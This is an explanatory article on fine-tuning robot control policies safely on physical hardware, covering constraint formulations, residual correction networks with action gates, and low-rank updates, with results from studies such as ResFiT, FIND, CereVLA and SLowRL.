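# Safe fine-tuning of robot policies on physical hardware

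## What can go wrong when a robot learns on real hardware

Safe fine-tuning of robot policies means improving a robot's learned controller on the physical machine while limiting the damage from bad attempts. The controller, or *policy*, turns what the robot senses (camera images, joint angles, sometimes forces) into its next motion command. Engineers usually train a first version in simulation or on recordings of people operating the robot. They then *fine-tune* it by training it further on attempts by the real robot. Some attempts fail, and a failed attempt by a steel arm can bend a gripper, ruin a workpiece or hurt somebody nearby.

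In *FORCE*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) used a Franka, a common single-arm laboratory robot, with one camera at the wrist and one at the side. With practice on the real robot, its success rate at cleaning a board rose from 50% to 100%, and the length of a trial fell from about 137 control steps to 44. Across all six tasks tested, the average success rate rose from 48.3% to 98.3%. Gains of this size are the reason to let a robot practise, but these figures do not cover what the arm did in the attempts that failed along the way.

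### Where the first version comes from

The arm's policy was a pretrained vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe the usual training method in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*. Developers train the network on images and text from the internet, and then on *demonstrations*, which are recordings of a person steering a robot through the task. For each recorded situation, training raises the probability that the policy will choose the action the person took.

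Training by imitation limits how well a policy can perform. The policy copies the hesitations and mistakes in its demonstrations. A slightly misplaced gripper also puts the arm in a position that no demonstration covers, where its next error tends to be larger. Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the accumulated error grows with the square of the task's length.

Reinforcement learning can get past the ceiling. The robot tries actions and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 for a clean board and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less. Because the reward may arrive only at the end, most methods also train a *value function*, or critic, which estimates the expected return after a given action in a given situation. Training then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates.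 On a real robot, somebody has to supply the reward. In *SmoothRL* (Gao, Nong and colleagues, 2026), an operator watched every attempt a two-armed mobile robot made during training and marked it a success or a failure by hand.

### Why the practice happens on the real machine

A crash in simulation damages no hardware, so it would be better to do all the practising there if the results always carried over to real robots. They often do. Policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. But the survey also lists many things that simulators get wrong. They treat bodies as perfectly rigid, use simplified formulas for contact, and mostly ignore wear and the way motors weaken as the battery voltage drops. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) adds that real electric motors respond in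 ways the simulator omits, so the same command produces a different force on the real robot.

Differences between simulation and reality most affect tasks that involve contact. In *PGDG* (2026), a study of two-armed manipulation, the simulator modelled a cardboard box as rigid. The real box compressed at the surface and its edges rounded, which lowered the friction, and unexpected slipping became the main cause of failure. *ReinforceGen* (2025) reports a similar gap. One imitation-trained policy succeeded in 40% of simulated trials and 25% of trials on the real robot, though the second figure is rough because it comes from only 20 trials.

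More training in simulation does not reliably help, because the policy can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. It may score well with a motion that works only under the simulator's incorrect physics. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that moving such a policy to the real machine can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. Training on hardware removes this problem because the physics is real.

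### How practice makes things worse

A value function learns only from actions that have been tried, so the policy has to try some that it would not otherwise choose. The standard method is to add randomness to its commands, but most random changes to a skilled motion make it worse. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a robot folding competition, describes this problem in a policy that issues *action chunks*, short sequences of future commands sent together. Random perturbations mostly degraded the chunks instead of producing useful recovery moves. Only human corrections reliably produced recoveries.

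Even exploration that looks harmless wears down a robot. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a robot designed to withstand exploration, with oversized motors and joints that cannot make its body parts collide, but the robot still wore holes in its feet while learning.

The other danger is that a round of training can make a working policy worse. Zhang and colleagues describe one mechanism, which they call initial unlearning. Before practice begins, many methods train the value function on recorded data and deliberately bias its estimates low, so that it does not overrate untried actions. The first returns from real practice are then far higher than those estimates, and the value function readjusts abruptly. In the meantime it ranks actions unreliably, and the policy follows that ranking. On a physical arm, this can cause erratic and dangerous motion. To prevent it, Zhang and colleagues collect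 some attempts with the existing policy and use them to correct the value function before online fine-tuning starts. In simulation, performance dropped immediately when they left this step out.

Gao and colleagues saw something similar on hardware. Their robot had to slit the tape on a cardboard box, and its success rate fell from 30% before practice to 20% after 150 attempts, then rose to 40% after 200 and 90% after 250. They think exploration probably caused the initial drop, but each figure comes from ten trials, so the drop is only one extra failure and may be due to chance. Anyone who had stopped at 150 attempts and installed the newest version would have worn the hardware without seeing any improvement.

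### Average limits and hard limits

Robot-learning papers usually state the safety problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states s, the available actions a, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward r(s, a). The constrained version adds a cost c(s, a). The cost is positive when an action produces a *violation*, meaning an event that the designers have defined as unsafe, such as a fall, a collision or an object leaving the workspace. Following Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and simplifying the notation a little, the problem is to find the policy that solves

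maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over attempts made with that policy, the sum runs over the time steps t of an attempt, γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later steps count for less, and d is the limit. Part of the appeal is that the cost has the same form as the reward. An algorithm can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize a single score, reward minus λ times cost, and raise λ whenever the average cost exceeds d.

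A limit on average cost can still permit collisions, however. Suppose that a collision has a cost of 1, discounting is negligible and the limit d is 0.02. A policy that collides in two out of a hundred attempts satisfies the limit. So does a policy that brushes the table once in every attempt, if each brush has a cost of 0.02. The constraint treats the two as equally acceptable, whereas a hard limit rules out both. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) write the hard limit in *Safe Score Matching* as h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step, where a positive h means a violation, so clean attempts cannot offset a bad one.

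The chance constraint lies between the two. It requires that the probability of any violation during an attempt stay below some δ. A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps per attempt can enforce it, because the probability of entering an unsafe state is never larger than that number. Wachi and colleagues point out that this is conservative. One contact that lasts fifty steps counts fifty times. Even with a limit per attempt, a violation can become likely over many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 250 independent attempts, about as many as the box-opening robot needed, is 92%.

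Hard limits can't always be met, because some states have no safe way out. An arm already swinging towards a shelf may hit it whatever the next command is. Li, Kim and Herbert therefore maximise reward only in states where a safe continuation exists, and in other states try to minimise the worst violation. Their method has to learn from data which states are which, so whether the physical robot stays within the limit has to be tested, even though the formula treats the limit as hard.

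The constraint describes the policy that training is meant to find, but during fine-tuning the robot also has to run every policy along the way. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) observe that common algorithms generally do not guarantee that the robot stays within the limit during learning. They prove a bound that holds throughout training with high probability, but their experiments did not fully meet its assumptions. They trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a humanoid and a small drone, so the experiments do not test the bound during training on hardware.

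### What breaks, and what can be mended

The cost c is a single number that covers very different kinds of events. The most routine is damage to the robot. *Models Matter* (2026) ran 22 tasks in parallel on real robots. It inspected robots and parts before and after every run, replaced parts when wear had begun to change the task, and repeated the whole run if a robot suffered an unrecoverable fault. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports more sudden accidents: lifting a bucket from a squat overloaded a wrist and stopped the robot, a turning base hit a cabinet, and an elbow struck a camera.

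The cabinet and the camera are examples of damage to objects, and so is the cardboard box. The blade had to enter a seam 2–3 mm wide, but the untrained policy consistently steered left and pierced the cardboard. Harm to people is much more serious. Li, Yin and colleagues give the examples of a misapplied surgical tool and an industrial robot that violates a safety zone. A cost function that covers both a scratched table and a struck hand has to assign a weight to each, and those weights determine how many scratches the algorithm treats as equal to one injury.

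It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. The overloaded wrist needed only a change of method (standing up before lifting), and the bumped camera needed recalibrating. Worn feet need new parts, and a pierced box can't be restored. Software engineers often recover from a bad release by restoring the previous version, and a policy's old weights are just as easy to restore. But Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) stress in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that this restores only the state of the computer, not a crushed object or a damaged gripper.

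Conventional reinforcement learning assumes that the system can eventually reach any state from any other. Wachi and colleagues note that a robot breaks this assumption if it cannot recover from a catastrophic action. Damage can also contaminate the training data. If an automatic success check does not detect that the gripper crushed the object, the attempt enters the data as a good example, and training reinforces the excessive force.

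### Five places for a limit

A limit can apply to the robot's actions, the size of each update, which weights can change, human supervision, or the release of a new version.

An *action gate* is a check between the policy and the motors that lets a proposed command through, alters it or replaces it. Because it works within a single control step, it is one of the few limits that can prevent a particular collision. However, it can only stop commands that its rule or model classifies as dangerous.

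Limits on the size of each policy update work more slowly. Training can penalise the distance between the new policy and the old one so that one batch of misleading data cannot change the robot's behaviour much, but small changes in a bad direction still add up over many updates.

Engineers can also restrict which weights may change. Gao and colleagues kept the *base policy* (the policy before fine-tuning) *frozen*, meaning its weights stayed fixed. They trained only a small attached network that added bounded corrections to the arm commands but not to the torso or head commands. Other methods limit the change to a low-rank update, a compact modification of the network's weight matrices. But a small change to the weights can produce a large movement unless something also bounds the output.

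In a *takeover*, a human supervisor replaces the policy's commands with their own. People recognise hazards that no rule covers, but they react late and get tired. Luo and colleagues remark that a late intervention may save the object without preventing the dangerous contact.

The last place to catch a problem is the release of a new version. An *update gate* is a test that the updated policy must pass before it may run on the robot, and it can block a policy that has become worse. It cannot prevent harm during the practice that produced the policy, because that practice has already happened.

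Luo and colleagues separate exposure before an update is accepted from exposure afterwards, and the five limits fall roughly into the same two groups. Before acceptance, the harm comes from exploration and from trying out candidates, and action gates and supervisors provide most of the protection. Afterwards, the new policy may enter states that the existing gate wasn't designed for, so a gate that worked for the base policy needs to be checked again.

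### Four measures that do not replace one another

The *detection rate* of an action gate is the share of unsafe actions it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe actions it flags. The *intervention rate* is the share of commands that a gate or a person replaces. *Remaining violations* are those that happen with every limit in place.

Suppose a policy issues 10,000 commands, 20 of which would lead to a violation. A gate with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate flags 19 of the 20, along with about 200 harmless commands, and misses one. If it replaces everything it flags, the intervention rate is 2.2%, and more than nine in ten interventions are unnecessary. If an update then makes the policy worse, so that 200 of the 10,000 commands are dangerous, the gate still detects 95% of them but misses ten.

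Even when a safety system flags a danger, the arm may be moving too fast to stop. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulation study in which a recovery controller steps in to prevent falls, distinguishes flagging a danger from preventing it. The study measures its catch rate in an offline test on 200 "doomed" handover states rather than by counting falls during training. The paper states that the method replaces neither emergency stops nor human supervision.

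The intervention rate is the easiest of the four to misread. A falling rate may mean that the policy has become safer, or that the supervisor has stopped paying attention. It meant something different in the box-opening experiments, where the operator intervened to keep successes and failures balanced for training. Luo and colleagues point out that people can also take over less often but supervise more overall, if they spend the time labelling outcomes and checking equipment instead.

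The number of remaining violations is the closest measure of what people care about, but it depends on the policy, the gate and the supervisor together, and on how much the robot attempted. If a gate blocks every command, there are no violations, but the robot learns nothing. Serious violations are also so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of safety. If 250 independent attempts pass without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% per attempt at the 95% confidence level.

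## Learning small corrections to a frozen policy: ResFiT and FIND

Roboticists call the small correcting network on the box-opening robot a *residual policy*, because it learns only the difference between the frozen base policy's action and a better one. This is attractive on real hardware because a limit on the network's output keeps each command close to the base policy's, and engineers can switch the network off to get the old policy back unchanged if training goes wrong.

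### How the correction enters the command

At each control step, the base policy takes in camera images and joint readings and proposes an action. The residual policy computes a correction from the same observations, and in some versions it also receives the proposed action. The software scales the correction, adds it to the proposal and clips the sum to the permitted range. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, write the result as

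a_comb = clip(a_base + α Δa)

Here Δa is the residual policy's output, and the factor α limits how much that output can change the command. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and α is 0.1, each component of the command can change by at most 0.1 in the action's units.

Fang and colleagues set up the network so that its first corrections are zero. The robot therefore begins practice with its old behaviour, whereas an ordinary untrained network would add arbitrary corrections to motions that already worked. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes an earlier residual method that also started from zero, and another, Policy Decorator, that limited the size of the correction.

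A small α preserves the old behaviour but also limits which errors practice can correct. If the base policy closes the gripper 3 cm to the left of an object, a residual policy that can shift it by only 1 cm will not produce a grasp. Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* that engineers have to tune α for each task.

### ResFiT on a two-armed humanoid

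In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a residual policy entirely on a real humanoid with five-fingered hands, using a method they call ResFiT (residual fine-tuning). The base policy issued action chunks, which a robot normally carries out without using new images. ResFiT computes a new correction at every step from the latest images, so it can respond if a hand slips halfway through a chunk. Correcting one command at a time also makes the learning problem smaller, because a single command for this robot contained 29 numbers and a whole chunk contained 870.

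ResFiT starts training with a warm-up in which the robot runs the base policy with random offsets added to its actions, so the robot's initial behaviour is close to, but not exactly, that of the base policy. After the warm-up, the residual policy supplies the corrections, and the learning software alternates between two updates.

One update improves several critics, which rate complete actions (proposal plus correction). For a stored step with reward r that led to a new state s′, it moves their estimates towards

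y = r + γ min Q(s′, a′_base + a′_res)

where a′_base and a′_res are the proposal and correction in the new state. The minimum runs over a random subset of the critics, so that one critic's overestimate does less damage. If the attempt has ended, the target is simply r. The other update changes the residual policy so that the critics' average estimate of its complete actions rises. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and half from practice.

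ResFiT reuses stored experience, so it needs much less practice than methods that discard old data, which gives a physical robot fewer chances to hit something. On a simulated task of putting a lid on a box, ResFiT converged after about 200,000 steps, while a residual policy trained with the standard algorithm PPO took 40 million.

The robot, a wheeled humanoid called Vega, has 29 controlled joints: seven in each arm, six in each hand and three that move the head. In one task, its right hand had to pick up a small woolly ball and drop it into a tote. The base policy, trained on about 1,000 demonstrations with four objects, succeeded in 14% of attempts. After 134 practice attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot data, success rose to 64%. In the other task, the right hand had to pick up a soft package and pass it to the left hand, which put it in a tote. Success rose from 23% to 64% after 343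 practice attempts, or about 76 minutes of data. Ankile and colleagues tested both policies from identical starting scenes, and the evaluator did not know which policy was running.

A person marked each attempt as a success (reward 1) or a failure (reward 0) and reset the scene. The robot had limits based on force sensors in its wrists and a check against collisions with its own body. Ankile and colleagues also describe the base policy as an implicit safety constraint. They report that policies trained without it moved faster and more aggressively, in ways unsuitable for a real robot. Their comparisons without a base policy were in simulation, so they show a difference in how the policies moved but don't measure accidents avoided. They acknowledge that the method still lacks the "safety rails" needed for unsupervised practice.

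The success rates also don't measure how hard the robot touches things. With the ball, the base policy failed mainly by hovering and missing the grasp. Those failures were gentle, but a policy that reaches the ball more often also touches things more often.

### Small corrections can add up

Corrections from a residual policy can add up over many steps even if each one is capped. Suppose each command tells a gripper how far to move from its current position, and engineers cap the residual policy's contribution at 5 mm per step. Ten corrections in the same direction can then move the gripper 5 cm off its original path, which takes half a second at 20 commands per second.

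The base policy may steer the gripper back, since its camera images show the new position. But if none of its training demonstrations had the gripper there, it can't be relied on to do so.

If the commands are absolute positions, as they were on the humanoid, ten offsets of 5 mm don't add up directly, because each command stays within 5 mm of the base policy's target. Drift can still build up if the base policy computes its next target from the displaced position. If the cap applies to joint angles, how far the hand moves depends on the arm's geometry. A shoulder offset of one degree moves a hand 70 cm away by about 12 mm, and offsets at the elbow and wrist can add to that.

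The accumulation is more serious when the robot is in contact with something. Many robot controllers act like a spring between the commanded position and the real one. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a target 5 mm inside a rigid surface makes the robot press on it with 5 N, roughly the weight of half a litre of water, and a target 5 cm inside makes it press with 50 N.

One remedy is a separate limit on position. Dodeja and colleagues capped each command to their Franka arm at 15 mm per axis and also confined the hand to a box, which measured 7 by 12 by 15 cm for inserting a peg. At ten commands per second, the hand could move 7.5 cm in one direction in half a second. That is more than the box's shortest side, so over longer periods the box limited the motion. It could not limit how hard the peg pressed on something inside it.

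Even a check designed to prevent collisions can have trouble with paths if it treats each action separately. In *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest one that meets a collision constraint. In simulation, the robot completed 62.8% of its tasks but only 47.2% without a collision, so about a quarter of the successes included one. The filter did not plan a route around obstacles, but adding waypoints that led the arm around the obstacle and back raised collision-free success only slightly, to 49.7%.

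### The execution gate in FIND

A residual policy can also make a good action worse, particularly early in training. The FIND system of Fang and colleagues therefore has an action gate that chooses at every step between the base action and the corrected one. It relies on a critic with ten output heads, each of which gives its own estimate of an action's value. Writing Q̄ for their average and x for the current images, robot state and instruction, the gate computes

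A = Q̄(x, a_comb) − Q̄(x, a_base)

and runs a_comb if A > δ, or a_base otherwise. The threshold δ is the smallest predicted improvement that justifies a departure from the old behaviour. If the average estimates are 0.64 for the corrected action and 0.60 for the base action, a threshold of 0.05 means that the base action runs. (These numbers are illustrative; the paper does not give its δ.)

Averaging makes the comparison less noisy but hides disagreement between the heads. Suppose nine heads output a value of 0.70 for the corrected action and one outputs 0. The average is 0.63, which exceeds the base value of 0.60 by more than the threshold of 0.02, so the correction still runs. A more cautious gate could treat the low estimate as a warning.

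Another weakness is that training adjusts the residual policy to increase the same average that the gate uses. If the critic overestimates the value of an action, the residual policy tends to learn that action, and the gate then allows it because of the same error. The gate protects best against corrections that already have low critic values, such as those from a residual policy that has not yet adjusted to the critic's current estimates.

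*BORA* (2026), a study of a dexterous robot hand with a frozen VLA, makes a similar comparison, but during training. It penalises the residual policy whenever the corrected action's estimated value does not exceed the base action's by a margin. The penalty discourages bad corrections on average but does not itself block them while the robot is moving.

Fang and colleagues tested FIND on a Franka arm with eight tabletop tasks in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down. The end of one task could serve as the start of another, so most resets were unnecessary. A vision-language model identified which tasks were possible in the current scene, and the software favoured those with low recent success. The same model compared photographs from before and after each attempt and gave a reward of 1 or 0.

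Over five training runs, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people in separate evaluations with 20 attempts per task. Versions without the gate improved much less, so the gate helped the robot learn. The experiment did not measure whether the gate also made practice gentler.

The closest thing to an incident log is a count of interruptions during one six-hour run. In 30 of the run's 456 attempts, a person had to rearrange the scene before practice could continue. The robot had dropped an object in an awkward pose 21 times, left objects in arrangements that were hard to separate seven times, and put an object out of reach twice. The count would not include a knock against the drawer, or a cube that fell hard but landed where practice could continue.

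### Predicting what a correction will do

*CereVLA* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also chooses between a frozen VLA's action and a corrected one, but bases the choice on predicted consequences. Its residual policy learned by imitation, from the differences between expert actions and the VLA's, and did not keep learning during the tests. The results therefore show how well the method selects corrections, but provide little evidence about the risks of learning through practice.

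Before each command, a learned model predicts how the corrected and original actions would each change the scene over one step. It then compares their progress, measured by how close the hand gets to the object during the approach and how close the object gets to its goal during placement. A separate classifier estimates whether the correction would help or hurt over a longer interval. Its training examples come from replaying a sequence of five corrected actions and a sequence of five original ones from the same starting point and checking which ended closer to the goal.

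The system suppresses a correction only if all of the following hold:

- the correction changes the action by more than a trivial amount;
- the one-step model predicts a sufficiently worse result;
- the interval classifier also scores it below a threshold;
- the predicted difference between the two outcomes is large enough to matter.

When the evidence is weak, CereVLA therefore runs the correction, whereas FIND runs the base action. Neither default is safe in itself. Zeng and colleagues state that they do not assume the VLA's original action is safe, and FIND's base policy failed in 45% of attempts.

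In an offline test on labelled examples, CereVLA's combined rule rejected 53.3% of the harmful corrections and kept all of the beneficial ones. The one-step model alone rejected 80% of the harmful corrections but kept only 75% of the beneficial ones. The combined rule's trade-off is reasonable if the aim is to finish tasks, but a designer worried about a crushed hand would probably accept losing some beneficial corrections to reject more of the harmful ones.

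"Harmful" here means reducing progress towards the goal, but when Zeng and colleagues score whole attempts, they define harm as turning a success into a failure. In one set of simulated tasks with the smaller of their two VLAs, unfiltered corrections turned 13.25% of attempts from failures into successes and 13.00% from successes into failures, for almost no net gain. With CereVLA, the figures were 15.50% and 6.75%. This is strong evidence that some corrections should not run. However, under this definition, an attempt that succeeds after a collision does not count as harmed.

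The task was to put an orange in a basket with a real SO-101, a low-cost arm. The frozen VLA succeeded in 57.5% of 40 trials, the VLA with unfiltered corrections in 82.5%, and CereVLA in 90.0%. CereVLA's lead over unfiltered corrections is only three trials, and the trials came from separate batches. Corrections made the commands jerkier, and CereVLA removed part of the increase. But Zeng and colleagues computed these motion figures from successful trials only, which leaves out the failures, where one would most expect violent motion.

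### When a value gate is also a safety gate

FIND's critic learns from a reward for success, so its gate blocks corrections that appear to make success less likely. Such a gate prevents damage only when the damage would also lower the expected task value. A well-trained critic will give a low value to a correction that sweeps the cube off the table, because that ruins the task, but it may give a high value to one that scrapes the drawer on the way to opening it.

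A robot might hang up a mug in 60% of attempts and never damage it. With a correction, it succeeds in 70% of attempts, but in 5% of attempts it chips the mug and still hangs it. With a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, the value is 0.60 without the correction and 0.70 with it. If δ is 0.02, the correction runs.

Now subtract a penalty c for each chipped mug. The corrected action's value becomes 0.70 − 0.05c, and the gate blocks it only if

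0.70 − 0.05c − 0.60 ≤ 0.02

which requires c to be at least 1.6. A penalty of 1 would cancel the reward for a success, and the correction would still run. The penalty has to be large, and the critic has to have learned about it from attempts in which mugs were chipped. For rare and serious harm there may be no such attempts, and nobody wants to collect them.

The reward also has to account for damage, and FIND's photographs cannot show an impact that leaves no visible mark. The vision-language model agreed with human labels on all 100 test pairs, but those labels recorded task success, so the result does not show whether the model can detect damage.

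Besides damage, a success reward can miss how well one stage of a task prepares for the next. In *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained residual policies in simulation to grasp a wrench, fit it to a nut and turn it. When each stage was rewarded only for its own success, a weak grasp received the same reward as a firm one, and the robot completed the whole sequence in 54.5% of attempts. Multiplying the reward by the predicted chance that the next stage would succeed raised this to 85.6%, although success at the individual stages hardly changed.

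In *MANIGUARD* (2026), a test suite for robot manipulation, 6% to 21% of each fine-tuned policy's successful attempts violated a written safety specification. The same kinds of unsafe behaviour also occurred on a physical robot. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found that policies ranked differently on success than on safety, and a small pilot on an SO-101 arm also produced unsafe successes. A critic trained only on success would get no training signal to rate those attempts below clean ones.

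It is possible to put harm into the reward. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Compliant Policy*, trained a residual policy for flipping boxes and cubes with the reward

r = r_task − r_safe − r_reg

The safety term r_safe is w_F · max(0, ‖f‖ − F_max), where f is the measured contact force, F_max is a ceiling below the robot's emergency force stop, and w_F sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is zero up to the ceiling, because the task requires contact, and grows with the force above it. The term r_reg penalises large or abrupt corrections. An attempt ends without the success bonus if it triggers the force stop, breaks the speed limit or reaches the goal by an unsafe strategy, such as sliding the object when it should be flipped.

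Jiang and colleagues trained this policy in simulation and tested it on a real Franka arm. In 40 difficult trials, with shoves, unfamiliar positions and a heavier object, it succeeded every time, while the base policy succeeded 35 times. On the cube task, average peak force fell from 10.0 to 8.5 N. They did not use a value gate, but a critic trained on their reward would give such a gate at least some information about force.

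### What the studies counted

Only one of the five studies in the table, by Dodeja and colleagues, reports safety violations. All five tested on hardware, but only three trained on it.

| Study | Where learning took place | Reported besides task success |
|---|---|---|
| Ankile and colleagues (ResFiT) | real humanoid | practice time; no violation count |
| Fang and colleagues (FIND) | real Franka arm | 30 scene recoveries in one run; no violation count |
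| Zeng and colleagues (CereVLA) | recorded data, before the tests | duration and smoothness of successful trials; no violation count |
| Jiang and colleagues | simulation | peak contact force and completion time on the real arm |
| Dodeja and colleagues | real Franka arm | safety violations in training and evaluation |

Q2RL, built by Dodeja and colleagues, trains a new policy that can choose completely different actions from the base policy's. This means it is not a residual method, but it has a closely related gate. One critic, frozen after an initial phase, rates the base policy's proposed action, and another, which keeps learning, rates the new policy's. The robot runs the action with the higher rating. The success rate over 20 trials rose from 70% to 100% for inserting a peg, and the success rate for assembling a pipe rose from 20% to 75%.

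For comparison, the authors trained IBRL, an older method that also chooses between the two policies by estimated value but starts with a random critic. During IBRL's practice on the peg task, the arm twice pushed so hard against the board that it faulted. Q2RL had no such violations. The authors credit a combination of the gate, the better starting estimates and a training penalty for straying from the demonstrations, so the gate's own contribution is unknown. Two faults against none is also thin evidence. The IBRL faults do show that choosing actions by value did not stop the arm from pushing too hard. The reward in these experiments subtracted a point for every time step, to encourage speed, and had no term for force.

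Another comparison policy, trained only on recorded demonstrations, caused four more violations during evaluation by issuing jerky commands. These counts include only events severe enough to be noticed. The arm had a force sensor on its wrist, but the experiments did not use it, so there are no measurements of pushes that did not cause a fault.

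## Restricting how far the weights may move: SLowRL on a four-legged robot

A residual policy leaves the base policy's weights unchanged. When training changes those weights, capping a correction no longer keeps the new behaviour close to the old. Engineers have tried to limit the risk by clipping how much each update can gain from changing the policy, penalising the policy for violations, and letting only a small part of the weights change. SLowRL, a system for a four-legged robot, combines clipping and a small set of trainable weights with an action gate that monitors for falls.

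### Clipping the change in probability

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) works in rounds. The robot acts with the current policy for a while, the software makes several training passes over the recorded steps, and then it discards them and the robot acts again. For each recorded action a in state s, PPO computes the ratio

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

which is how likely the new policy is to choose that action compared with the policy that chose it. PPO also estimates the action's *advantage* A, meaning how much better it turned out than the value function expected. Training then maximises the average of

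min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

With ε = 0.2, a common setting, a good action stops adding to the score once it has become 20% more likely, and a bad action once it has become 20% less likely. If an update makes a bad action more likely, the minimum is the unclipped term, so training can still undo the mistake.

Clipping removes the incentive to change the policy further but doesn't prevent it. The same weights control the robot in every state, so an update that suits some steps can push the ratio past 1.2 on others. The limit is also relative to the latest policy, so changes can add up over many rounds. Suppose a joint command varies randomly around the policy's average with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Shifting the average by about 1 degree makes a command that was one standard deviation above it 20% more likely. Twenty rounds of such shifts in the same direction move the average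 20 degrees. The formula also has no term for danger, so a fall matters only as far as it lowers the reward.

### Charging for violations

Lagrangian methods, which maximise reward minus λ times cost, adjust the price λ after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(C − d))

where C is the measured average cost, d is its limit and β sets how fast the price reacts. The price usually starts near zero and rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit, so on hardware the robot would pay for a suitable λ in falls.

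At every update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current one and whose predicted average cost stays within the limit d. It measures closeness by the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two policies' action probabilities differ. The predictions come from recorded steps and simplified formulas that hold only near the current policy, so the real cost can still exceed d.

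*SafeExplorer* tested both methods in simulation with a limit of 0.05 falls per attempt. On a simple two-dimensional running robot, both ended within the limit. On a model of the Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, CPO ended at 0.96 falls per attempt and the Lagrangian method at 0.38. Over all of training, CPO fell 37,364 times and the Lagrangian method 12,859 times, while PPO with no constraint fell 17,458 times. On another four-legged model, CPO also missed the limit but cut falls from about 37,600 to 838. Constraining falls can therefore help a great deal, but not reliably. These policies learned from scratch, and constrained methods have also done poorly on pretrained ones, as the next section describes.

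SafeExplorer's own method fell 830 times on the Go1 model. It reduced falls 21-fold compared with PPO, but only 2.8-fold when the falls that occurred while its recovery controller was learning are included.

The choice of cost function also matters. A further test assigned the constrained methods a cost for every step outside a region around the normal standing posture, instead of for falls. On the model where CPO had done well, both methods stayed within the new limit but fell at least nine times as often as SafeExplorer.

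### Letting only a low-rank part change

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which came from work on language models, limits which changes training can make. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds a second path:

h = W₀x + BAx

Only A and B change during training. At *rank* 1, A is a single row and B a single column, so Ax is one number, and the layer's output shifts along B in proportion to it. Training can therefore change the layer's response to only one combination of its inputs, and only along one output direction. Each additional rank adds another input combination and output direction.

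The saving is large. A layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs has 160,000 weights, and a rank-1 update to it has 800.

B starts at zero, so BA is zero and the robot begins with the base policy's behaviour, apart from exploration noise. A starts with random values. If both started at zero, neither could learn, because the gradient for each is multiplied by the other.

Low rank limits the kinds of change that can be made to the weights, but the change can still be any size. Doubling every entry of B doubles the change in the weights, and the rank is still 1. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026), which adjusts how high a robot policy carries objects, therefore treats the number of trained weights and the distance they move as separate quantities. It measures the distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights.

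Some evidence suggests that a lower rank also means less movement in practice. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) found that language models with one to three billion weights drifted further from their original policy as the rank increased. They also derived an upper bound on the drift for a simplified one-layer network. That bound grows with the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of steps, so even a rank-1 update can move far if the learning rate is high enough or training runs long enough.

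### How SLowRL combines them

Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, applied low-rank updates to the Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot. Its base policy had learned in simulation to trot and jump by following planned positions and timings for each foot. For fine-tuning, the team froze this policy and its value function, attached rank-1 updates to every layer of both, and trained the updates with PPO. This cut the number of trainable weights by about 99%.

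At every control step, an action gate checks the state of the robot's body. If it predicts a violation, such as a forward or sideways tilt beyond a set limit, a recovery policy takes over and returns the robot to a stable standing posture. The recovery policy was also trained in simulation, from starting positions across the robot's operating range and with varied masses, friction and pushes. It uses no information about the task, so the same policy works for trotting and jumping. In 2022, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* had already described a similar handover, which reduced falls in simulation by 48.6% on average across four tasks and was also used on a real robot.

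The handover complicates the PPO update because the ratio ρ is defined for actions the old policy chose, and during a recovery another controller chooses them. SafeExplorer leaves those steps out of the policy update but still counts their effect on the return. A version that treated them as the policy's own actions, and lacked SafeExplorer's other additions, fell 3.4 to 11 times as often as SafeExplorer. Daneshmand and colleagues do not say how SLowRL handles such steps.

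SLowRL uses rank 1, based on a comparison of ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8 with 75 minutes of training each. Rank 1 regained the original performance fastest, and the higher ranks did not overtake it in 230-minute runs. The paper's explanation is that the base policy can already trot and jump, so it needs only a simple adjustment to new physics.

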